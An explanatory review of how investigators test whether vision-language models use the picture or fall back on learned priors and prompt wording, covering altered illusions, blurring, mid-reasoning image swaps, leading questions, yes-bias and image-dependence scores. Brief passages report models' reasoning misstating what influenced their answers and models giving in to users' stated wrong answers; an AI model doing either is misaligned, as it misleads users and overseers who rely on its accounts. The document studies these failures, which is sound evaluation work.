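The image generators DALL-E 3 and Flux sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to make one usable picture, and people filtered the output. Without pictures, GPT-4o gave the usual answer to 92% of the questions and none of the unusual answers. With pictures, it gave 66.17% of the unusual answers, while people gave 98.33%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is mainly of historical interest. The score also partly reflects the wording of the test, because a statement hinting at the usual answer came before each question.

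The published scores are averages, so they do not show how many questions a model answered correctly for all three pictures. GPT-4o missed 203 of the 600 unusual answers and 27 of the 300 usual ones. Depending on how much those errors overlapped, it answered all three pictures correctly for between 70 and 198 questions. The three pictures also differ in more than one fact, so even the full set of three is a weaker test than an edited pair.

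### Altered illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. A model that answers "the same size" may have compared the circles, or it may have learned the textbook answer. Making the circles unequal distinguishes these possibilities because the textbook answer is then wrong.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this for 27 classic illusions. For every picture, they also made a control without the misleading surroundings. The Ebbinghaus control, for example, has only the two circles. They asked each question in two opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?") and counted a picture as correct only if both answers were right. The last column divides the drop in accuracy on the illusions by the drop on the controls.

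| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered | Ratio of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

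Averages alone would not distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Haiku 4.5, since both score 48.1% on the illusions. But GPT-5 almost never answered correctly when the image had been altered to change the answer, while Haiku did about equally well on the original and altered versions.

GPT-5's score fell 87 points on the illusions and 44 points on the controls, which had no famous illusion to recognise. About half of the fall on the illusions could therefore come from difficulty seeing the difference, or from a general tendency to answer "the same". The other half is better evidence of a memorised answer. A low ratio does not show that a model sees well. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the lowest ratio in the table because it did badly on every altered picture, with or without the illusion.

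An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures of size illusions by 64 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can see the difference once the instruction suppresses its memory. But a model that only switched its answer from "the same" to "different" would produce the same result. GPT-5 can have been right on at most 16% of the originals after the 84-point drop, so its pair score must have stayed low.

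GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the researchers made the alteration stronger. This is puzzling because a larger difference should be easier to see. Until someone explains it, the ratios are best treated as rough.

### Degrading the picture in steps

Investigators can also blur or mask a picture gradually and record when the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues did this on twelve benchmarks with three small models, using seven levels of blur, the strongest of which hid the outlines of objects. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. In one of their examples, the model answered A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A as the blur increased, which did not count as unchanged even though the first and last answers were the same.

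The rule reduces lucky matches. On a question with two options, a random guess about one blurred picture matches the original answer half the time, while seven independent guesses all match it only 0.8% of the time. But models don't guess independently. A model given seven grey smears may well give the same default answer to all of them, so the rule prevents fewer lucky matches than this calculation suggests.

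Averaged over the benchmarks, 29 to 48% of answers stayed the same at every level of blur. The effect looks especially strong on RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE's yes-or-no questions. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right.

A model could produce those RePOPE figures by sensibly answering "no" whenever it cannot make out the object. Its original "no" answers would all stay the same. On a set with roughly equal numbers of each answer, these make up about half the total, and most are correct. Accuracy would drop towards 50% because the correct "yes" answers would change to "no". Counting unchanged "yes" and "no" answers separately would show whether this happened.

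Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested the more worrying case, in which a model still answers "yes" after the object is removed. They first damaged POPE pictures at random. Deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered two models' scores by only about 3 points, but the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens carried traces of the deleted ones. Blacking out 75% of the picture itself lowered seven models' scores to 76 to 81%, compared with 94 to 98% on intact pictures and 50 to 57% with no picture.

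They then took pictures that did contain the object in the question, such as a baseball glove, and removed it in three ways:

| What happened to the object | Models' rate of answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| Left in place | 93–99% |
| Its exact pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
| A rectangle around it blacked out | 44–84% |
| Replaced with an unrelated object | 27–63% |

Blacking out the glove's exact pixels leaves a glove-shaped silhouette, which is good evidence of a glove. A rectangle hides the shape, but if it covers a baseball player's hand, "yes" may still be the best guess. Replacing the glove is the fairest test because the right answer is then "no", provided the picture contains no second glove. The models still often answered "yes", probably in large part because of the surrounding scene. The scene is part of the picture, so these errors don't come purely from the language prior.

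Lan and colleagues also offered "unknown" as an answer. With heavy noise over the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 78%, and the other models 0 to 16%. With no picture, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B never chose it. A model that answers "unknown" for a noisy picture may therefore still make up an answer when the picture is missing.

Blurring a picture removes information without changing the true answer. A blurred blue banana is still blue, so an unchanged answer is often correct. Blur suits questions about small details or printed text, and greyscale suits questions about colour. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a more targeted test, which blurs only the part of the picture the question is about. The output stayed the same on 40 to 97% of samples from perceptual benchmarks, even when a linear probe on the vision encoder could detect the blur. The probe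 result shows that the encoder registered the change, but the blurred region may still have contained enough evidence for the answer.

Blurring a picture also does more than remove information. Luo and colleagues found that, on questions whose correct answer was the usual one, GPT-4o did worse with a degraded picture than with none. A model's explanations can help show what it is relying on. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B what some cows were eating, it answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what it claimed to see to the general fact that cows eat hay.

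### Swapping the picture during reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, often with remarks such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models really do check the image after writing such remarks. They let a model reason about one picture, added "Wait, let me check the image again" to its text, replaced the picture with a similar one that has a different answer, and let the model continue.

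The 800 picture pairs come from benchmarks of mathematics and academic questions. Annotators chose a detail that determines the answer, such as a value in a diagram, and used an image generator to change it. Both pictures in a pair have the same resolution, so the number of image tokens stays the same. Models did about equally well on the two pictures when they saw each one with no earlier context, with average gaps of at most 6.3 points.

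All 15 models did much worse after the swap. ERNIE-4.5-VL-Thinking fell furthest, from 79.9% to 19.6%. In most families, the "thinking" version, trained to reason at length, lost more than the ordinary "instruct" version. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points as a thinking model and 17.9 as an instruct model. The researchers also tried giving two of the models a new message from the user, asking them to check the picture again:

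| Model | New picture alone | Swapped during reasoning | Swapped, with a user request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The last column shows that the models could read the new picture even with all their earlier reasoning still in context. They mostly failed to do so when the prompt to look again was part of their own text. A user's request may work partly by implying that the first answer was wrong, but a model would still have to read the new picture to correct it.

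The added sentence may have been unnatural for the models, so the researchers also swapped the image at points where a model had written a remark like "wait" by itself. Accuracy was about the same or lower. It also fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the original reasoning, which may explain why thinking models did worst, since they write more. Doubling the attention weight on image tokens raised the 8B thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so its low accuracy was at least partly due to paying too little attention to the image.

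In ordinary use a picture does not change halfway through an answer, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to rely on what it has already written. The test shows that "let me check the image again" is poor evidence that the model checks, though it does not show that the earlier reasoning ignored the first picture. A user who wants a check is better off asking for it in a separate message, or starting a new conversation without the old reasoning. Shi and colleagues could not test commercial models because outsiders cannot continue those models' half-finished answers with a different picture.

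*A Heart Means Recursion* (Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models from 2026 by adding a picture of a simple coloured symbol to a programming problem. The problem has two equally good solutions, one recursive (a function that calls itself) and one that uses a loop. Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always wrote the loop. When the prompt included a red heart and an instruction to look at it, they always wrote the recursive version.

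The models' reasoning often misreported this influence. When a symbol changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of recursive solutions by at least 10 percentage points, 71.5% of the model's reasoning texts described the symbol as irrelevant. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. When a symbol had no measurable effect, 74.7% of its texts described the symbol as decisive. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers measured each symbol's effect on 20 solutions, so a 10-point change is only two solutions and could easily occur by chance. Still, because the errors ran in both directions, a model's account of how a picture affected its answer needs checking against what happens when the picture changes.

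### Artefacts, hard pictures and reasonable doubt

Editing can leave traces such as smeared edges or odd lighting. If only the altered pictures contain them, a model may fail because of the traces, or learn to treat them as a sign that the usual answer is wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by putting the ordinary pictures through the same image generator as the altered ones. Two annotators who did not know the intended answer then labelled each picture, and the researchers kept only the pictures for which both gave the intended answer.

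The annotators' check also removes pictures that people find hard to read, but a picture that is clear to a person can still be hard for a model. Wang and colleagues therefore asked the same kinds of question about plain shapes, for which there is no usual answer. Larger models did well on these, so they had at least the basic skill needed to answer such questions.

Even a model with good vision may be more accurate if it favors its prior over what it detects in a strange picture. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the model mistakes four legs for five in 1% of pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, it will detect five legs in about 101, and about 100 of those detections will be wrong, so "four" is more likely to be the correct answer even when the model detects five. In a test where half the dogs have five legs, the same policy fails on every altered picture, and the model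 has no information showing that the odds have changed.

Worked examples can help show whether a model fails on altered pictures because of its prior or because it lacks a skill. Wang and colleagues showed models up to 32 pictures with correct answers, mixing ordinary and altered ones, before asking about a new picture. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught it the answer format, it should have gained similar amounts on both. Much of the original failure therefore came from the prior rather than a missing skill.

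Some of the gain may come from the model simply learning that the usual answer is often wrong in this test. On leg counting, the same model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, as would happen if it had become slightly too likely to reject the usual answer. Examples also didn't reliably improve accuracy when models had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task where they had no prior to overcome but counted poorly.

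The same study tested models from two families released in 2026. On a mix of 650 ordinary and 510 altered pictures, 16 examples raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 75.2% to 86.6% and Qwen3.5 27B's from 44.1% to 74.5%. The GPT, Claude and Gemini scores on altered pictures given above all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current versions. Anyone can test a current model by making a few dozen pairs of original and altered pictures from their own collection, checking that a colleague can see each change, and running the model on them with and without examples.

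## Testing with altered wording

An investigator can also keep the picture fixed and change the text. Suppose a model correctly answers "blue" when asked "What colour is the banana?" but accepts the false colour in the prompt "Describe the yellow banana." Since the picture was the same, the difference must come from the wording.

When a model wrongly describes a banana as yellow, the error may come from a prior learned in training or from a prompt that called the banana yellow. Asking the question in neutral wording helps to distinguish the two. If the error disappears, the prompt caused it; if it remains, the cause is the prior or poor vision. Neutral wording also fixes an error caused by the prompt, but correcting one caused by a prior takes further training, worked examples or a check against another source.

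### Overstating a count

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested how models respond to prompts that overstate the number of objects in a picture. They first asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to count the objects, and kept only the pictures for which each model's count was correct. They then asked that model to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed, for example four waterlilies when there were three.

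With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count but accepted the false one in roughly 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they accepted the false count in up to 80–90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered, so they would describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Rudman and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to accept the number in a prompt when they are less sure of what they see. When asked for the count directly, the models put most of their probability on the right number for up to four objects and spread it over neighbouring numbers for larger counts. The link between confidence and conformity was moderate in two models (correlations of 0.37 and 0.46) and weak in the third (0.1). Some deference is sensible, since a user who mentions seven birds may have counted better than a model that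 gives six and seven similar probabilities, but this doesn't justify accepting a number as implausible as fifty-nine cats.

The researchers also looked for the parts of the language model responsible. Each layer contains many attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. The researchers disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with an average, and ranked them by how often this restored the true count. Then they disabled the top few together.

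| Model | Heads disabled | Repeats the false count | Gives the true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Disabling the heads raised accuracy on the direct counting question by 4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed it by about a point in the other models, so these heads do little for counting itself. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on false counts, so a different task is a fairer test. They used prompts with false colours, such as "Describe the purple banana" for a yellow one. Disabling the same heads reduced how often the models went along with the false colour, from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

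LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but are built on the same language model, and five of their ten most influential heads were the same. The tendency to copy from the prompt therefore seems to come mostly from the language model.

### Asking about an object that isn't there

A question can also imply something false without stating it. For example, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" assumes that the batter is wearing a cap. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a benchmark built around such questions. It has two sets of 3,000 pictures, with four questions about each picture. For a baseball scene, three of the questions ask whether the picture contains a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth is the logo question, which a model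 passes only if it rejects the assumption that there is a cap.

To choose the plausible object, the researchers counted which objects tend to appear together across their pictures and took the likeliest one that was missing from the scene. These are the percentages of correct responses on one of the two sets:

| Model | Present | Absent, unrelated | Absent, plausible | Same absent object, taken for granted |
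|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues, who also offer a training method to reduce these errors, conclude that learned associations and text in the instruction cause more invented content than weak vision does. Their best evidence is in the last two columns, where the picture and the missing object are the same, but scores are 17 to 48 points lower when the question assumes that the object is there. Part of that drop may come from the format, since a model can answer a direct question with "no" but has to correct the assumption in the other question without being asked.

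The evidence that vision is good enough is weaker. Rejecting a statue at a baseball game requires little visual information because the prior also favours "no", but rejecting a cap requires looking closely at people's heads, where a helmet could be mistaken for a cap. Some of the errors in the third column may therefore be perceptual errors.

### Combining a suggestion with a stored prior

V-FAT is a benchmark of 4,026 questions that tries to separate the two influences. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, arranged it in three levels:

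- Level 1 pairs an unusual picture with a neutral question, so only the stored prior favours the wrong answer.
- Level 2 pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that asserts something false about it.
- Level 3 pairs an unusual picture with a prompt that asserts the usual answer, so the prior and the suggestion agree against the picture.

The cleanest comparison is between levels 1 and 3, which both use unusual pictures. On free-answer questions, all twelve models did worse at level 3, by 3 to 13 points. On multiple-choice questions, ten did worse, but only three by more than 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 92.1% to 95.4%, perhaps because an explicit false claim drew attention to the conflict.

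Level 2 uses different pictures, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. GPT-5.1 scored 83.1% on multiple-choice questions at that level, compared with about 77% at the other two. The researchers describe level 3 as a test of whether the prior and the suggestion amplify each other. Testing that would require a fourth combination, ordinary pictures with neutral questions, to show how much a suggestion lowers scores when the prior doesn't support it.

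### Rewording without a suggestion

Wording can change a model's answer even when it makes no claim about the missing fact. Fang and colleagues had models fill in a missing word in a caption. Given "A man holding a __ at the dinner table", Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered "corn". Given "At the dinner table, a man is holding a __", it answered "baby". Both captions describe the same scene, but the second lowered the text-only score for "corn" from 0.996 to 0.885, where 1 is the strongest pull towards the wrong word.

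The researchers collected 500 pairs like this, 100 for each of five models. They used language models to generate the rewordings and kept those that weakened the prior while mentioning the same visual cues. The five models also had to pass the yes-or-no perception checks, including those whose right answer was "no", so a model could not pass by always answering "yes".

These pairs are good evidence that a prior can override something the model has perceived, but not of how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for the effect. Another of their results suggests that the override is fairly uncommon in this task. Among captions where a model had passed all the checks, it filled the blank correctly 93 to 98% of the time when the score was below 0.99 and 90 to 96% of the time when the score was higher.

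Some pairs are harder to interpret than others. In one, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is holding "up to her __". When the researchers changed this phrase to "in front of her __", the answer changed from "nose" to "face", but the new phrase arguably makes "face" a likely answer whatever the picture shows.

### A user who states the wrong answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested the most direct kind of suggestion in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They asked five reasoning models about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. When a model answered correctly, they repeated the question in a new conversation and added a user message supporting a wrong answer.

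When the user plainly stated the wrong answer, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted it 79% of the time, Mistral Small 4 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 60%, Grok 4.2 53% and Gemini 3 Flash 31%. When the user expressed strong confidence in the wrong answer, the rates fell to between 10 and 25% for four of the models and to 53% for Mistral. The models may treat a plain statement as information, but one with "I'm certain" as an opinion. The researchers also tried three other phrasings of each kind of message on a subset of the questions. The differences between kinds of message were about twice as large as those between phrasings of the same kind, but the effect of phrasing is still a reason not to rely on a single wording.

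These rates probably overstate the effect of the user's message slightly, because some answers, such as lucky guesses, would have changed on a second attempt anyway. On the pathology questions, the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, so any change counted as giving in.

Susceptibility varies a great deal by task, as small runs on newer models also suggest. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, gave models a text hint and marks on the picture that both pointed to the same wrong option. On recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed the hints in none of 48 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. On coloured polygons, Luna followed them in 12 of 34 cases and Haiku in 15 of 36. On questions about art style and visual similarity, Luna followed them in 19 of 22 cases and Haiku in 19 of 21. This fits the counting result if the models were least sure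 about style and similarity, but nobody measured their confidence here.

### The bias towards "yes"

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which researchers call acquiescence. Many vision-language models similarly tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is in a picture. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some text-only models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Training can also reverse the bias. In *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA and Qwen favoured "yes" before training on preferred and rejected answers, and "no" afterwards.

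A bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can change a model's score even if its vision stays the same. Suppose two models can each identify the right answer to 60% of the questions, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". One model answers "yes" to all the rest, and the other answers "no".

| Questions whose answer is "yes" | Accuracy if unsure means "yes" | Accuracy if unsure means "no" |
|---|---|---|
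| 20% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 92% | 68% |

The "no" model appears far better on the first set and far worse on the last. A balanced set removes this difference but hides the bias, so investigators should also report how often a model says "yes" and how often it correctly answers both questions in a pair whose answers are opposite.

In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) evaluated LLaVA-1.5 7B on Winoground, a test of whether captions match pictures. The model answered "yes" to 95.4% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Its accuracy was 53.4%, but it answered both questions in a pair correctly only 7.4% of the time.

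Chan and colleagues linked the bias to attention on the text before the picture, which consists of a start marker and the system prompt. Earlier studies had found that this text often receives over 70% of a model's attention while contributing little to the answer. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, Chan's team moved all of this attention to the picture and the question, in proportion to what each already received. On Winoground, the rate of "yes" answers fell to 75.4%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose to 19.5%. Removing the attention without redistributing it changed little.

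On HallusionBench, which includes illusions and charts, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 58.0% when all of the extra attention went to the question, and to 51.5% when all of it went to the picture. The model was therefore paying too little attention to the user's question as well as to the picture.

The intervention lowered accuracy on one of the six benchmarks, MME, from 79.0% to 72.8%. The model already answered "yes" too rarely on MME (42% of the time, when "yes" was correct for half the questions), and the intervention reduced this to 29%. Chan and colleagues argue that a coarse impression of the picture helps on MME, while the other benchmarks require fine detail. A simpler explanation also fits their figures. The intervention reduced "yes" answers on every benchmark, which helped where the model had answered "yes" too often and hurt where it had not. The gains on pairs do show that the bias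 had kept the model from using information it had. Most of the experiments used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so the account needs testing on current models.

### Asking three versions

An investigator should ask each important question in a neutral version, a leading version that suggests one answer and a counter-leading version that suggests another. For the blue banana, these could be "What colour is the banana?", "I think the banana is yellow. What colour is it?" and "I think the banana is blue. What colour is it?" The spread is the highest accuracy across the three versions minus the lowest.

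Results from Rahimiakbar and colleagues show why testing one version of a prompt is not enough. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named the colours of 50 of 100 polygons with no hint, 96 with helpful hints and 2 with misleading ones. The score of 96 is not evidence of good vision, because the helpful hints contained the answer. The hints combined text with marks on the picture, and the marks alone gave scores of 91 and 4, so the 94-point spread does not measure the effect of wording alone. Warning the model that the suggestion came from an earlier annotator who might be wrong did not help much, as it still followed misleading hints in 43 of 49 cases.

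A few precautions make the spread easier to interpret:

- Avoid negative questions such as "Don't you agree that there is a fork?" *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a "yes" to these can mean either agreement or disagreement.
- Add a control version with a true but irrelevant sentence about the picture, a kind of text used in *When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026). If that changes answers too, the model is reacting to extra text in general.
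- Keep the picture and the question in the same order. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), putting the question first cost the main model 8.1 points on a benchmark of paired questions, with the content unchanged.
- Keep the balance of "yes" and "no" answers fixed when changing how many questions mislead. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) does this by replacing misleading questions with neutral ones that have the same answer, so a yes-bias affects every version of the test equally.

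A small spread doesn't mean the answers are right. A model that calls the blue banana yellow in all three versions has a spread of zero, and finding the cause then requires changing the picture or examining the model's internal states. When the spread is large, users have a more immediate remedy, which is to leave the answer they expect out of the question.

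## Measuring how much each word depends on the image

A description of a hundred words can mix details from the picture with details that the language model supplied. To separate them, an investigator can compare the probability of each word with and without the image, keeping the question and all the earlier words the same:

score = log p(word | image, question, earlier words) − log p(word | question, earlier words)

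Suppose a model describing a kitchen gives "bowl" a probability of 0.30 with the picture and 0.01 without it. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, which is 30, so "bowl" scores 3.4 nats. If "yellow" has a probability of 0.60 with a picture of an ordinary banana and 0.50 without it, its score is 0.18. A word that the picture makes less likely has a negative score. With the blue banana, the probability of "yellow" might fall from 0.90 without the picture to 0.30 with it, a score of −1.1, but a model that samples its words could still write "yellow".

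The model first writes its description. The investigator then runs the finished text through the model twice, once with the image and once without, and records the probability of each word both times. This requires access to the model's probabilities and the ability to give it text to continue, which mostly limits the method to downloadable models.

A score of 3.4 means the picture made "bowl" thirty times as likely as the text alone did, but the picture may still not contain a bowl. A score of 0.18 means "yellow" was almost as likely from the text alone, though the model may still have used the banana's colour. The score also has a maximum, because no probability can exceed 1. A word with a probability of 0.50 without the image can gain at most 0.69 nats, while one at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Words such as "the" score near zero because grammar predicts them.

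Some researchers average the score over every word the model could have written at that point, weighting each word by the probability the model gives it with the image. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. Unlike the single-word score, which measures whether the picture favoured the word the model wrote, KL divergence measures how much the picture mattered at that point in the text. The geometry comparison in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* used an estimate of KL divergence.

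### Choosing what "without the image" means

The probability without the image is harder to obtain than it looks in the formula. An investigator can leave the image out, replace it with a blank one, set its features to zero or add heavy noise to it. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* uses noise at step 900 of 1,000, which leaves faint traces of the image. Those traces still affect the supposedly image-free probability, so some scores will be too close to zero.

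The choice of what replaces the original image can reverse the conclusion. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) describes tests in which models chose an action from a picture of a road. SmolVLM chose the same action 90.3% of the time when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but only 9.7% of the time when there was no image. MiniCPM-V 4.5 always changed its action when the picture was blank, noisy or missing, but kept it 98.6% of the time when the picture showed a different scene. It therefore seems to depend entirely on the image when tested with a blank picture, but hardly at all when tested with another scene. It probably chose nearly the same action for every ordinary road and a different one for anything that didn't look like a road. These figures compare whole actions rather than word probabilities, but the same problem affects scores based on word probabilities.

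In probability theory, removing the image means averaging over all the pictures that could go with the text. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) approximates this by running the same text with a fixed set of real photographs, one for each kind of object in the dataset. A dataset with 80 kinds of object therefore needs 80 extra runs. The method avoids abnormal inputs but gives every photograph equal weight. After the words "the kitchen has a sink and", a proper average would give most of the weight to pictures of kitchens, but this method counts a photograph of a giraffe as much as one of a kitchen. This lowers the estimated probability of "oven" without the image, so an expected detail looks more dependent on the picture than it is.

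Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared four substitutes for the image by using the score to adjust what a model wrote and then grading the answers. Zeroed features got the best grade (3.55), followed by an embedding trained to represent "no image" (3.48), shuffled features (3.22) and noise (3.15). These grades show which substitute improves answers most, but another could still measure dependence better. It is sensible to calculate the score with both a missing image and a mismatched one, and to distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

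### When earlier words carry the picture's information

Suppose a model writes, "The banana is blue. Its blue skin has a few dark spots." The first "blue" might have a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.01 without it, for a score of 4.1. The second might have 0.90 and 0.88, for a score of 0.02. The second score is low because the model can copy the colour from its own first sentence. The colour in that sentence came from the image, so the low score understates how much the second "blue" depends on the image.

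Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested when a model's answer stops depending on the image. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B drawings of coloured shapes and asked how many shapes of a given colour were in one quarter of the drawing. The model reasoned in writing before it answered. Partway through, the researchers blocked attention from the new words to the image tokens but kept everything the model had already computed. Accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points when they did this just before the model wrote the first colour it needed, but did not fall when they waited until the text contained enough to work out the count.

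They also replaced the stored image states with states from a recoloured drawing that had a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count when the swap came before it had written the colours, but not measurably when the swap came afterwards. This suggests the early loss wasn't just disruption from tampering with the model. However, by the time of the later interventions, the model had also reasoned for longer and may already have settled on an answer, so the experiment doesn't prove that writing the colours made the difference. The result also comes from one model and one artificial task.

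Identical text can depend on the image to different degrees. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning in two conditions, which differed in whether the question's tokens could draw on the image, and then blocked access to the image. Accuracy fell by 6 points if those tokens had been able to draw on it and by 14 if they had not. Some visual information had probably remained in the states computed for the question. An investigator calculating the word score therefore has to remove the image from the start and recompute everything, or that information will remain in the image-free run.

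The same substitution happens across a conversation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, found that facts in an assistant's earlier replies could replace the image in later turns, but facts it had not mentioned could not do so reliably. They also made the image unavailable after the first turn in 2,064 ten-turn conversations. Loss on the reference answers rose by an average of 0.322 nats per token, but it fell in 25.3% of the conversations. The later questions in many conversations therefore didn't need the image, which the average alone doesn't show.

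One remedy is to score a whole claim. Log probabilities add up along a text, so the scores of its words sum to:

claim score = log p(claim | image, question) − log p(claim | question)

This counts the colour where it first appears, and repeating it later adds almost nothing to the score. To score a later sentence separately, the investigator removes the earlier sentences from both runs and rewrites the later one to stand alone, for example as "The banana has blue skin." Without the picture, the model can no longer copy "blue" from earlier text. If the probability of "blue" is 0.50 with the picture and 0.01 without it, the score rises from 0.02 to 3.9.

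Removing earlier sentences also helps when one of them is false. If a model has invented a dining table, its own text makes "chair" likely in both runs. Once the table is removed, the score shows whether the picture favours a chair. But the deletion also removes legitimate context, such as the fact that the room is a kitchen, so the scores with and without the earlier sentences are both worth reporting.

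A claim's total also includes words that have little to do with the fact in question. Comparing two claims that differ in one word removes most of their effect. For the blue banana, "blue" scores 4.1 and "yellow" scores −1.1, so the picture raises the log-odds of "blue" over "yellow" by 5.2 nats.

### How well the scores find invented objects

Researchers often test these scores by having models describe photographs and checking the objects they mention against a list, as CHAIR does. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented item is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

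Zhao and colleagues calculated the score with zeroed image features and got an AUROC of 0.588 on 50 photographs. On 100 photographs it was 0.574, with an average score of 0.185 for invented words and 0.211 for the rest. Averaging the scores over a whole caption gave an AUROC of 0.464, which is worse than guessing. The lowest-scoring tenth of words contained the most invented words, but they made up only 1.60% of that tenth, so flagging every word in it would produce mostly false alarms.

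Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the score had a higher AUROC than two measures of the model's uncertainty, entropy (0.380) and confidence (0.401). But a measure with an AUROC below 0.5 is informative when reversed, and reversing these two would give 0.620 and 0.599, both slightly better than the new score.

The test was also harder than necessary. The 100 captions contributed 9,397 words, about the total for captions of this kind, so the comparison apparently included words such as "the" and "with". These count as correct but have low scores, which makes the inventions harder to pick out. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues scored only objects, used real photographs for the image-free run, and got much better results. The table gives their averages over two sets of photographs and three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

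| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 0.622 |
| Change in uncertainty when the image is removed | 0.745 |
| KL divergence between the two runs | 0.802 |
| Change in the word's raw score, before softmax | 0.822 |
| Attention to the image | 0.803 |
| Prelim Attention Score | 0.850 |

The change in the raw score is the closest of these to the word score defined above. For LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO photographs, it reached 0.766, well above the 0.574 to 0.588 in the other study, which also used COCO. The difference probably arises because the studies chose different words and substitute images, though they also differed in other ways.

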